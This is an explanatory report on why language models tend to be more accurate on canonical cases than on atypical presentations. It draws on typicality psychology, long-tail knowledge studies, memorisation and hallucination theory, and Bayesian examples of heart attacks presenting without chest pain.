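# Why language models succeed on canonical cases but fail on atypical presentations

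## What is a canonical case, and what makes another case atypical?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous collections of text. People use them to suggest diagnoses, research case law and write software. Researchers in all three fields have reported that models that do well on the standard, widely documented form of a problem often do worse on an unusual form of it.

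A canonical case has the features that textbooks, training text and practitioners most associate with its category. An atypical presentation belongs to the same category but lacks the usual features or has unexpected ones. For example, a heart attack patient with crushing chest pain is a canonical case, while one with only nausea and fatigue is atypical, even though the right diagnosis is the same for both.

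This report examines the claim that language models identify the heart attack more reliably in the first patient than in the second, and that something similar happens with court decisions and computer programs. This difference in accuracy is called the accuracy gap, and a model can show one even if it is very accurate overall. The gap is usually attributed to the models' learning from text rather than to the cases themselves. That explanation is harder to establish, because doctors miss unusual heart attacks too. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 434,877 American heart attack patients in which those without chest pain were significantly less likely to be admitted to hospital with the correct initial diagnosis.

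### Typicality in psychology

The idea that some members of a category are better examples of it than others comes from psychology. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and colleagues at Berkeley found that people agree closely on how good an example of a category something is, even when they disagree about where the category ends. They judge a robin a better example of a bird than a penguin, though they agree that both are birds. Rosch (1978) pointed out in *Principles of Categorization* that English speakers will call a penguin "technically a bird" but would not say that of a robin. People are also quicker to confirm that typical members belong to a category, and they name those members first when listing examples. Psychologists call this pattern the typicality effect.

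Psychologists measure typicality by asking people to rate how good an example of its category each item is. In *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* (Uyeda and Mandler, 1980), 50 students rated each item from 1 (a very good example) to 7 (a very poor one). Among birds, the robin averaged 2.16, the duck 3.94 and the chicken 4.32.

In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that the members of a category that people rate as more typical tend to share more attributes with other members. They gave 400 students the names of everyday things and 90 seconds per name to list attributes. The names came from six categories, such as furniture and fruit, with 20 members each. Each attribute scored one point for every member that had it, and a member's total was the sum of its attributes' scores. For example, a member with three attributes, shared by 16, 14 and 9 members, would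 score 39. These totals correlated closely with typicality ratings that other people had given earlier. Hardly any attribute applied to all 20 members of a category, so a checklist of required features could not have produced the ratings.

In Rosch and Mervis's account, typical members of a category share many attributes with its other members and few with members of other categories. They related both properties to cue validity, which is the number of times a feature occurs with the category divided by the number of times it occurs across all the relevant categories. Feathers have a high cue validity for birds, and swimming has a low one. Most heart attack patients have chest pain, but so do many people with other conditions. Nausea is a poor cue on both counts, since only a minority of heart attack patients report it and many other illnesses cause it.

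The best-known explanation of the typicality effect is prototype theory, which holds that people carry a summary of each category, a list of features weighted by how common they are, and classify a new thing by how well it matches. A robin matches nearly all the heavily weighted features in the bird summary, while a penguin matches few. In the main rival, exemplar theory, people instead compare the new thing with the examples they remember and choose the category with the greatest total similarity. Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* describes both theories. Either can explain the typicality effect, so the effect can't show which is right. Rosch herself warned against treating the prototype as an object in the mind, and called talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction". Experimenters observe graded judgments, so there need not be a single canonical heart attack;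 there may only be cases nearer to or further from the centre of the category.

Typicality here means how closely an instance resembles the other members of its category, and it depends partly on who is judging. Gupta, Haarer and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Language Typicality Effects in a Multilingual Large Language Model*, suggest that a researcher stationed in Antarctica might find a penguin a typical bird. They compared typicality rankings from speakers of five languages. Average correlations between pairs of languages ranged from 0.25 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement.

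They also asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini for ratings. Its rankings correlated with those of native speakers at 0.69 in English and 0.74 in French, but at only 0.17 in Portuguese, where the human data came from children. Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, found low agreement between Italian speakers and a set of smaller models on narrower categories, such as types of dog. So some models rank typicality much as people do in some settings, but that alone does not show that they make more mistakes on atypical cases. A model could rate a penguin as a poor example of a bird and still classify every penguin correctly.

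### The medical definition

*Diagnostic difficulty and error in primary care* (Kostopoulou et al., 2008), a review of misdiagnosis in general practice, defines an atypical presentation as one that has a shortage of prototypical features and may also have features with unexpected values. A feature is prototypical if it is frequent among patients with the disease, appears when the disease is advanced, or is commonly listed in textbooks. Herpes encephalitis, a viral infection of the brain, usually raises the number of cells in the spinal fluid, so a normal count in a patient with the disease is an unexpected value.

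Shikino, Shimizu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of ChatGPT-Generated Differential Diagnosis for Common Diseases With Atypical Presentation*, used this definition to grade 25 real cases on a four-level scale. A case of asthma was at the most typical level, and a case of a tear in the wall of the aorta was at the most atypical. Qin, Liu and Nguyen (2024), in *Enhancing Healthcare LLM Trust with Atypical Presentations Recalibration*, instead had language models score each symptom in an exam question from 0 (highly atypical) to 1 (typical).

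The definition offers three standards for what is prototypical, and they can conflict, which is a problem for both uses. *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024) shows how such labels change over time, using the example of loss of taste in COVID-19, which doctors regarded as atypical early in the pandemic but not later. Patients were losing their sense of taste before textbooks described the symptom. The written standard is especially important for a language model, because the model learns about patients only from descriptions of them.

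Researchers do not agree on what makes a presentation atypical. A 2025 review by Harada and colleagues found 56 papers on atypical presentations and diagnostic error, but only 34 defined "atypical presentation" or explained how to measure it. Definitions varied even for a single condition. Several teams studying heart attacks counted every patient without chest pain as atypical, while another counted only those whose main complaint was throat discomfort.

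The choice changes the numbers a good deal:

- In *Absence of chest discomfort in type 1 NSTEMI patients*, a study of one hospital's records of a common type of heart attack, roughly 80% of patients reported chest discomfort. Another 10–15% had breathlessness without it. Only 5–10% had neither, and the patient with nausea and fatigue would belong to this last group.
- *Clinical profile of acute myocardial infarction* gives a figure of almost one third for patients who report no chest pain on admission, counting heart attacks together with closely related emergencies.
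- In *Typical and atypical presentations of myocardial infarction*, 106 of 267 heart attacks, or 39.7%, counted as atypical, on a definition that took in shortness of breath, abdominal pain and jaw pain.

Some of the spread must come from differences between the patients, but the cases in a test set built on the narrowest of these definitions would be far more unusual than those in one built on the broadest. A reader who sees only the label "atypical" cannot tell which definition the test set used.

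Cardiologists have begun to drop the word "atypical". The *Fifth Universal Definition of Myocardial Infarction* (2026) discourages both "typical" and "atypical", because the symptoms that doctors label atypical are more common among women and the label may delay their diagnosis. This objection is fair in the clinic, but the terms remain standard in research on diagnostic error and on language models, where they describe how far a case lies from the usual account of its category.

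### Four kinds of unusual case

Studies of language models often put under one heading cases that are unusual for quite different reasons.

A case can be typical of a rare category. Friedreich's ataxia, for example, is an inherited disease of the nervous system that most doctors seldom or never see, but a patient whose illness begins with neurological symptoms has the ordinary form of it. The equivalent in law is a court decision that hardly anyone cites. These categories form the long tail, where each category is rare but there are so many that together they make up a large share of cases.

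A common disease can also present in a rare way, as when a heart attack causes only discomfort in the throat. The disease is well known, but it is hard to recognise in this form. Sometimes both the disease and its presentation are rare. For example, Friedreich's ataxia occasionally starts outside the nervous system, and Harada and colleagues cite a European study in which those patients waited significantly longer for a diagnosis.

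Other cases look familiar except for one detail that changes the answer. Suppose a customer slips on a wet floor and sues the shop. The shop was careless and the injury is real, as in many claims that succeeded, but the customer filed the suit one day after the legal deadline. Researchers call the filing date a discriminative feature, a detail that separates the right answer from its closest rival. This case and a copy in which the customer filed two days earlier form a counterfactual pair. Unlike the throat patient's case, the late claim closely resembles the standard one, so anyone who judges by overall resemblance will get it wrong.

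Last, a familiar task can come in an unfamiliar medium, such as a rarely used programming language. Sorting a list of names is a standard beginner's exercise, and a model has seen it solved many times in Python, one of the most widely used languages. The logic is the same in Racket, a small language used mainly in teaching and research, but examples are scarce. A wrong answer in Racket may be due to unfamiliarity with the language, and therefore weak evidence of how well the model understands sorting.

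A remedy for one kind of atypical case may do nothing for another. Giving the model a reference document could supply the facts about Friedreich's ataxia or the grammar of Racket. It would help less with the late lawsuit if the model had already learned the rule on deadlines but did not apply it. A benchmark score averaged over all four kinds can show a gap without indicating its cause.

### Frequency, difficulty and missing information

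Typicality is also easy to confuse with three other properties, each of which can lower accuracy by itself.

Frequency affects how typical something seems, but less than shared features do. Robins are more common than penguins in most places, and they are also more typical birds. But people see rugs about as often as tables, and in Uyeda and Mandler's ratings of furniture, where lower scores mean more typical, a table scored 1.26 and a rug 4.60. Rosch also reports experiments with invented categories in which people encountered every item equally often but, once they had learned the categories, still sorted the typical items faster. In medicine, typicality and frequency often coincide because the canonical form of a disease is usually its most common form. The frequency of the disease itself, its base rate, is separate, so even a rare disease can have a canonical case.

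An atypical case is not always difficult. A heart attack that presents with nausea and fatigue is atypical, but it is easy to diagnose once an electrocardiogram shows the standard signs. Canonical cases can also be difficult. Every textbook on algorithms covers the red-black tree, a method of keeping data in order, but programmers still get it wrong.

Without that electrocardiogram, the same patient is an example of missing information. Most tests of medical models use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. If a vignette mentions only nausea and fatigue, a stomach infection is the more likely explanation, and a model's answer of "stomach infection" is sensible given that information. Kostopoulou and colleagues listed atypical presentations, non-specific presentations and very low prevalence as separate sources of difficulty.

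Misleading information is a separate problem. Harada and colleagues use the name "chameleon" for features that belong to the textbook picture of some other disease, as when a stroke causes only psychiatric symptoms. The doctor then has evidence, but it suggests the wrong diagnosis. A fair test of typicality would therefore compare two patients with the same disease and equally informative findings, and few collections of real cases allow that.

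### How language models learn

In pretraining, developers run a very large body of text through a neural network, which assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the fragment that actually came next more probable. Over trillions of fragments, the network learns a great deal of grammar, many facts, and common associations. In post-training, developers train the model on examples of good answers, people's judgments of which answer is better, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

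Two later developments, reasoning models and agents, affect how far older findings still apply. A reasoning model is post-trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, which gives it a chance to consider and reject the first diagnosis that fits. An agent is a language model that can use tools, run code and act on the results over many steps, so it can look up a court's filing deadline or run a Racket program and read the error message. Many of the best-known measurements of the accuracy gap come from 2023 and 2024 models that answered immediately and from memory, so their scores are weak evidence about an agent of late 2026.

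## Why would training on text favour typical cases?

A pattern that appears a million times in a language model's training text shapes the model far more than one that appears twice. Most explanations of the accuracy gap start from this fact but differ on what happens to the rare pattern. The model may never learn it, may learn it but fail to recall it, or may give a more familiar answer instead. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the research, lists causes at every stage from pretraining to the choice of each output word. Some have much better evidence than others. Nearly all of the evidence comes from trivia questions, ciphers and other convenient tasks, so applying it to an unusual heart attack requires further inference.

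### Exposure

The most direct explanation is that models do badly on topics they have rarely read about. According to Badhe and colleagues, a rare fact produces few adjustments to the network during pretraining, and later adjustments from more common material can undo them. A network also represents more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and the interference mainly affects those it has learned weakly.

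In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured the effect on trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for "In what city was the poet Dante born?" BLOOM-176B, one of the largest open models of the time, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

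To check whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, the researchers looked at how people did. Human annotators were most accurate on the questions with the fewest documents, which suggests that the questions themselves were not confusing. The result doesn't mean that people know obscure facts, because the annotators had the relevant text in front of them.

A stronger test was to change the training data. Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), then trained another without the documents they had matched to a sample of the questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents, but hardly changed on those that had lost few, because the first model had done badly on them too. This is good evidence that seeing more documents about a question makes a model more accurate on it, although the document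 counts were rough. Only about 60% of the matched documents the researchers sampled and read contained anything relevant to the question.

These models are now several generations old, but the pattern has not gone away. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. For 16 of the models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, this formula fitted the scores reasonably well:

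quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

Here P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The ratio of the first two coefficients is about 3.2, so under this formula a model ten times larger does equally well on a topic roughly 1,600 times rarer (10 to the power 3.2). Model size accounted for 42% of the variation in scores and topic frequency for another 18%.

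For the largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the correlation between scores and topic frequency was close to zero across all 24 topics. The model scored 0.90 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million scholarly works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32, but a topic with only 32 works offers few references to recall. The study is also correlational and was done without access to any model's training data.

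The likely reason for the failures has changed in the newest models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. To test storage, they gave the model the Wikipedia passage leading up to a fact and checked whether it could complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. To test recall, they asked about the same fact without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the 2,150 facts tested.

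Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from the most-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least-visited fifth. But when it answered immediately, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts and only 63.3% of the stored rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering cut this gap from about 21 percentage points to 12.5. Wikipedia covers fairly prominent subjects, so the model may well have stored a smaller share of facts about little-cited judgments or unusual symptoms.

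GPT-5 also recalled more stored facts when the question followed the order of the original text (82.9%) than when it reversed that order (74%). Reasoning shrank this gap from 9 points to 2. Medical textbooks mostly go from a disease to its symptoms, but a doctor has to work from the symptoms to the disease. Calderon and colleagues did not test diagnosis, but the result suggests one way a model could have read about an atypical presentation and still miss it.

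Exposure less obviously explains failures on common diseases, since models have read an enormous amount about heart attacks, for example. But Kandpal and colleagues found that when a question's subject and answer rarely appeared together, how often either appeared alone made no difference to accuracy. By analogy, a model could read a great deal about both heart attacks and sore throats without learning that a heart attack can cause a sore throat.

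### Memorising the exceptions

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that under certain conditions no learner can work out the unusual cases from the usual ones. In Feldman's model, each category is a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background. Subgroups of heart attacks could include those with crushing chest pain, only breathlessness, or only throat discomfort. If the subgroups' frequencies are long-tailed, many subgroups will contribute exactly one example to the training data. When nothing else in the data indicates the right label for that example, the learner has to memorise it or get it wrong.

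The theorem puts a price on failing to memorise:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of once-seen examples the learner gets wrong

τ₁ is the average frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once in the training data. Feldman considers a case with 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, where the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent as the first, and so on. About 17% of the time, a training example is then the only example from its subgroup. A learner that fails to fit these examples adds about 7 percentage points to its error rate, on top of a minimum of about 15% with ten categories.

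Some examples that appear only once in the training data are worth memorising because they come from subgroups common enough to turn up again. Others are one-off anomalies or mistakes. A learner cannot distinguish the two kinds from a single example, so it must memorise both to benefit from the useful ones.

Experiments on language had given similar results two decades earlier. Many researchers then believed that deleting exceptions from the training data would help a program generalise, because many exceptions are errors. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* (Daelemans, van den Bosch and Zavrel, 1998) tested this belief with a program that stored all its training examples and classified each new one by the most similar stored example. The four tasks were pronouncing words, labelling parts of speech, finding simple noun phrases, and deciding which word a prepositional phrase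 belongs to.

They scored each example's typicality by dividing its average similarity to examples of its own class by its average similarity to all the others, an approach that draws on Rosch and Mervis. The example "excluding categories of food" scored about 94.5. Its "of" phrase belongs to the noun "categories", as "of" phrases usually do. "Accuses Motorola of turnabout", where the "of" phrase belongs to the verb, scored 0.01.

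The researchers then deleted between 1% and 50% of the examples, starting from either the least or the most typical. In labelling parts of speech, deleting the least typical 1% significantly lowered accuracy, but the program could lose up to 10% of the most typical examples without significant harm. For prepositional phrases, the corresponding figures were 5% and 20%. In the other two tasks, deleting even 1% from either end lowered accuracy, and in pronunciation the largest deletions lowered it more when they removed typical examples than when they removed atypical ones. Exceptions in language often come in small groups ("accuses" behaves like "robs" and "deprives"), which helps explain why a single stored exception can be useful later.

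Both results concern programs that sort examples into fixed classes, so neither shows that language models fail on atypical cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, notes that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to more typical datasets. The results do indicate that incomplete memorisation mainly harms performance on rare cases. A model that can store only some of its training text can still reconstruct the textbook heart attack from thousands of overlapping descriptions, but it cannot reconstruct a presentation that appeared once and that it did not store.

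A model may also need fewer memorised examples than the theorem suggests if it can combine them. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that memorising rare examples can help a model do this. For example, a model that knows which nerves serve the heart and the throat might link throat symptoms to a heart problem without having read about a patient with both.

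### Facts that appear exactly once

A related mathematical result about generating text rests on an estimate that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting will be of a new species is roughly 20%. Similarly, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data gives an estimate of how much that data leaves out.

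Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, used this estimate to set a minimum rate of false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". Their theorem applies to base models, meaning models that have been through pretraining only. With a probability of at least 99%,

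error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and δ measures miscalibration.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers. Suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then s is 0.20, the second term is about 0.005 and the third is about 0.015, so a well-calibrated base model asked about the same mix of people would give a wrong date at least 18% of the time.

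A finished product can avoid such errors despite the bound. A model that answered "I don't know" to every doubtful question would make none of them, but its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that could improve its predictions by a simple rescaling of its probabilities would not have finished learning. Post-training can make δ larger.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on lists of facts about films. As the share of once-seen facts rose from 0% to 100%, false output rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about those facts. This cut false output by up to 40% without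 changing the share of once-seen facts, as expected from the δ term. In similar tests on larger language models, false output also rose with the share of once-seen facts.

How much this matters for atypical cases depends on whether their answers are arbitrary. The theorem assumes that the correct answer to each question is random and unrelated to the others. That assumption fits birthdays and the page numbers of court decisions in the law reports, but it mostly doesn't fit diagnoses, because physiology links symptoms to diseases.

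Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, make a similar point about science, where some unseen statements are far more plausible than others. They trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the output against results published after the models' training data ended. Models got more of these new results right when a larger share of the facts in their training data appeared only once. Rare facts can therefore help a model produce true statements it has never read, although they also raise the risk of false ones.

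*Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of the 2023 bound becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus, unless one also assumes that all unseen facts are equally probable on average. Kalai and Vempala also note that the titles of published articles usually appear many times, so there is no statistical reason a model must invent them. The false references that Smith and colleagues counted must therefore have some other cause, such as limited storage.

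### A pull towards probable answers

A model may have all the information it needs and still err towards a familiar answer. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) demonstrates this with shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

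This evidence is unusually clean because the encoded message completely determines the answer, and an improbable sentence is no harder to decode than a probable one. Trivia questions and medical cases seldom allow such a comparison. The form of the task also affects accuracy. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) cites 2024 work by Prabhakar and colleagues in which GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B did well with cipher shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common in print, and worse with the others.

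Reasoning models reduce the effect, but the early ones did not remove it. McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). o1's accuracy ranged from 47% on the least probable messages to 92% on the most probable, and it wrote longer chains of reasoning for the improbable ones. In one example from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 decoded a message correctly, but its written reasoning repeated the objection that the output "does not make sense in English". An agent can avoid the problem by writing a few lines of code to do the decoding, but no such program exists for diagnosing a patient.

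Favouring the typical case can also be reasonable. Someone reading a smudged letter is right to guess the likelier word, and a doctor with incomplete findings is right to consider the more common disease. It becomes an error when the evidence already determines the answer, as it does with a cipher. Most diagnoses fall somewhere in between, so the gap between typical and atypical cases that even an ideal reasoner would show needs separate treatment.

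Language models can give an impossible sentence a higher probability than a possible one when the words in the impossible sentence go together. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) compared the probabilities that base models gave to pairs of sentences differing in one word. One pair was "The cure for the disease was discovered by the guest" and the same sentence ending in "medication". A guest discovering a cure is odd but possible, while a medication discovering one is impossible, even though "medication" fits the subject. On such pairs, every model they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The models did much better when the impossible word was also unrelated to the subject, as in a cure discovered by a stamp.

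Larger models did no better. The researchers followed one family of models, ranging from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, throughout training, and none ever scored above chance on the hardest pairs. An atypical presentation can mislead a model in the same way if its symptoms are strongly associated with the wrong disease. But the study was limited to 154 pairs in English and 57 in Mandarin, all involving objects doing what only people or animals can do, and the frequency of individual words also affected the results. It also measured only the probability of sentences, and a post-trained model might well answer correctly if asked whether a medication can discover a cure.

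The last step in producing text can also favour typical cases. Many systems choose each word at random from the most probable candidates and discard the rest. Badhe and colleagues argue that this can exclude a correct but rare word. This seems plausible for the name of an obscure disease in a short answer. It should matter less when the model has first written out the findings, since the right name may by then be among the probable candidates.

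### Human preferences

Post-training could strengthen the preference for typical answers, because much of it relies on people's judgments of which response is better. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of responses to the same prompt that raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to prefer the more typical response, meaning the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. The researchers connect this with many psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

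In their account, a response's reward is its true quality plus a bonus that grows with its probability under the base model. Training on such rewards raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 1. Suppose a base model gives the typical answer a probability of 80% and an atypical one 20%, and raters consider them equally good. With a power of 2, the probabilities become about 94% and 6%.

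This explains why post-trained models tend to tell the same few jokes better than it explains wrong diagnoses. The raters were comparing equally correct responses, so their preference for familiar text did not make the answers less accurate. A response can also name a rare disease in ordinary prose, so favouring typical text is different from favouring typical answers. And where raters or a computer can recognise the right answer, the reward for being right can outweigh the reward for being familiar. But if a case misleads the raters too, and two diagnoses look equally good to them, familiarity may decide which one the model learns to give. That remains a conjecture, because the paper is mainly about variety in tasks such as writing stories.

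There is firmer evidence that the tests developers use encourage guessing. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". Under such scoring, guessing can never do worse than admitting doubt, and in an unusual case the best guess will often be the standard diagnosis. Badhe and colleagues also describe how post-training can have the opposite effect, teaching a model to hedge or decline when a question is obscure. Both habits lower the score on unusual cases, but a doctor would much rather a model hedge or decline than guess.

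### What gets written down

What is rare in the world is often not rare in text, although the argument so far has assumed that it is. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) pointed out in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* that large collections of text mention people murdering more often than people blinking. Writers record what is worth remarking on and leave out what everyone takes for granted.

Medical and legal publications often record unusual cases. Doctors publish case reports because a patient surprised them, and few journals would print an account of an ordinary heart attack. Medical teaching also routinely covers heart attacks without chest pain. Appellate courts mostly write opinions about disputes in which both sides had something to argue. Claims that both parties know to be hopeless, or that they settle, may leave no published opinion. Kalai and Vempala suggest that many facts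 that appear only once in a large corpus are unremarkable, such as those in the notes of public meetings.

The exposure account therefore predicts that a model should do well on a presentation that is rare in clinics but often described in journals, and badly on a fairly common variation that nobody has written up. The model might also suggest rare diagnoses too readily, because they appear in its training text more often than their base rates warrant.

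Over-reporting need not cancel out the advantage of the canonical case, though. A case report usually describes one patient, while thousands of textbooks, leaflets and websites repeat the standard list of symptoms. To find out which effect is larger for a given presentation, researchers would have to count the training documents that link it with the diagnosis, as Kandpal and colleagues did for Dante and Florence. Developers of most leading models do not publish their training data, so researchers use substitutes such as the number of scholarly works on a topic. Hospital records would be a poor substitute because they show how often a presentation occurs in patients, not how often it appears in documents.

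## Would an ideal reasoner also do worse on atypical cases?

A model that remembered every medical text would still misdiagnose some atypical cases, because the details in those cases often fit a different disease better. A gap in accuracy between typical and atypical cases therefore does not prove that a model is matching shallow patterns. Some of the gap may come from the cases themselves, and finding out how much requires estimating how well an ideal reasoner could do with the same information.

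### A worked example

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. For a choice between two diseases, such as a heart attack and gastritis (inflammation of the stomach lining), it can be written as:

odds of heart attack after the evidence = odds before × (how often the evidence occurs in heart attacks ÷ how often it occurs in gastritis)

Suppose 1,000 patients come to a clinic, 100 with a heart attack and 900 with gastritis. These figures and the ones that follow are invented. Chest pain occurs in 60% of the heart attacks and 2% of the gastritis cases. Nausea and fatigue alone occur in 10% of the heart attacks and 40% of the gastritis cases. The remaining patients have other symptoms.

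| Symptoms | Heart attacks | Gastritis cases | Chance of heart attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest pain | 60 | 18 | 77% |
| Nausea and fatigue alone | 10 | 360 | 2.7% |

A reasoner who always names the more likely disease will answer "heart attack" for everyone with chest pain and "gastritis" for everyone with only nausea and fatigue. That reasoner identifies all 60 canonical heart attacks and none of the 10 atypical ones, an accuracy gap of 100 percentage points. Nobody with the same information could get more patients right, because answering "heart attack" for the second group would correct 10 errors and create 360 new ones. The 10 missed heart attacks are unavoidable errors, in the sense that even the best use of the available information would miss them.

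Suppose a blood test is 50 times more likely to be positive in a heart attack than in gastritis, whatever the symptoms. For a patient with only nausea and fatigue, the odds of a heart attack start at 10 to 360, or 1 to 36. A positive result raises them to 50 to 36, a chance of about 58%, so "heart attack" is now the better answer. A reasoner who sees that result and still answers "gastritis" because the symptoms look like gastritis has made an avoidable error. The answer will still be right by luck for the roughly 42% of these patients who do have gastritis.

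With enough evidence about the same patients, an ideal reasoner's accuracy gap can disappear. If the test is positive in 90% of heart attacks and 1.8% of gastritis cases, a reasoner who follows the odds will identify 9 of the 10 atypical heart attacks and 54 of the 60 canonical ones, which is 90% of each group.

### Enough evidence to overturn the usual answer

A model's mistake was therefore avoidable if the case contained enough evidence to overturn the usual answer. Without that evidence, the mistake reveals very little about how the model reasons.

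Shift ciphers pass this test easily. Medical cases are harder to judge, since nobody has published the frequency of every combination of findings in every disease. Researchers can instead write cases with a known balance of evidence. For *Selective processing of clinical information related to correct and incorrect diagnoses*, a 2024 eye-tracking experiment with junior doctors, an internist wrote 12 vignettes. Each included some details that favoured the correct diagnosis and some that favoured a plausible wrong one, but overall they favoured the correct one. An emergency physician then diagnosed the cases independently. That check matters because people who know the answer tend to overestimate how clearly the evidence pointed to it. Researchers can also edit one decisive detail of a familiar case and see whether the model changes its answer.

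A model that receives vignettes one at a time also has no indication that the researchers chose them all for being unusual. If it uses the base rates of an ordinary clinic, which would be reasonable, it will do badly on cases with weak evidence.

### When a missed case is deadly

Naming the most likely disease maximizes the number of correct answers, but it treats all errors as equally bad. Sending a heart attack patient home can be fatal, while an unnecessary blood test wastes a little time and money.

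In the invented example, testing all 370 patients who have only nausea and fatigue would find 9 heart attacks, or about one for every 41 tests. Leaving aside the harm from false alarms, testing them all is worthwhile if missing a heart attack is more than 41 times as bad as doing a test, and most people would say it is. So even when gastritis is the most likely diagnosis, it can be a poor reason to send the patient home.

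So what counts as a failure depends on what the researchers asked for. A model that lists gastritis first and heart attack second, and recommends the blood test, has handled the patient well, but a benchmark that scores only the first diagnosis would mark it wrong.

### How doctors recognise a disease

Doctors seldom calculate odds like these. According to an influential theory, they store what they know about each disease as an illness script, a mental outline of how the disease usually arises and develops. *The influence of medical expertise, case typicality, and illness script component* (Custers, Boshuizen and Schmidt, 1996) describes three parts of a script. Enabling conditions are facts about the patient that make the disease more likely, such as age, past illnesses or heavy drinking. The fault is what has gone wrong in the body, and the consequences are the resulting complaints and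 signs.

*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a young woman who clutches the left side of her head and says her headache started slowly. Her doctor thinks of migraine at once and expects to hear about severe, pulsing pain and sensitivity to light. If she confirms a few such features, the doctor may assume others, such as relief from sleep, without asking. An unexpected fever would bring to mind a second script, for brain abscess, and the doctor would look for findings that distinguish the two.

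Scripts make canonical cases quick to recognise, but the right script may never come to mind in an atypical case. In a 1982 study cited by Custers and colleagues, doctors almost always settled on the correct diagnosis when it was among their first ideas, but missed it about six times out of seven when it was not. Recent language models fail in a similar way, often storing a rare fact but not producing it when asked.

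In their own experiment, Custers and colleagues named a disease, presented a short case and asked for the probability that the patient had that disease. The 30 experienced family physicians gave an average of 80% when the patient's background and symptoms were both prototypical. The average fell to 60% when only the background was atypical, 57% when only the symptoms were, and 41% when both were. For patients who clearly had something else, it was 8%.

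Bayes' rule requires a drop of this kind when the evidence is weaker, so the drop is not an error, although nobody knows whether 41% was the right figure. The experimenter had also told the physicians which disease to consider, an advantage they would lack in a clinic.

### How often doctors get atypical cases wrong

How many patients count as atypical depends heavily on the cut-off. Two reviewers rated how typical the symptoms and signs were for 930 outpatients with confirmed diagnoses who presented at a Japanese university hospital in 2019. Of these patients, 21.7% were atypical under a lenient cut-off and 6.7% under a strict one.

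Atypical presentations were linked to diagnostic errors under the lenient cut-off, but the link was weaker under the strict one. Errors were most common in patients whose presentation was slightly to moderately atypical. Perhaps a very strange case prompts doctors to investigate further. But only about 60 patients met the strict cut-off, a small group for studying an uncommon event.

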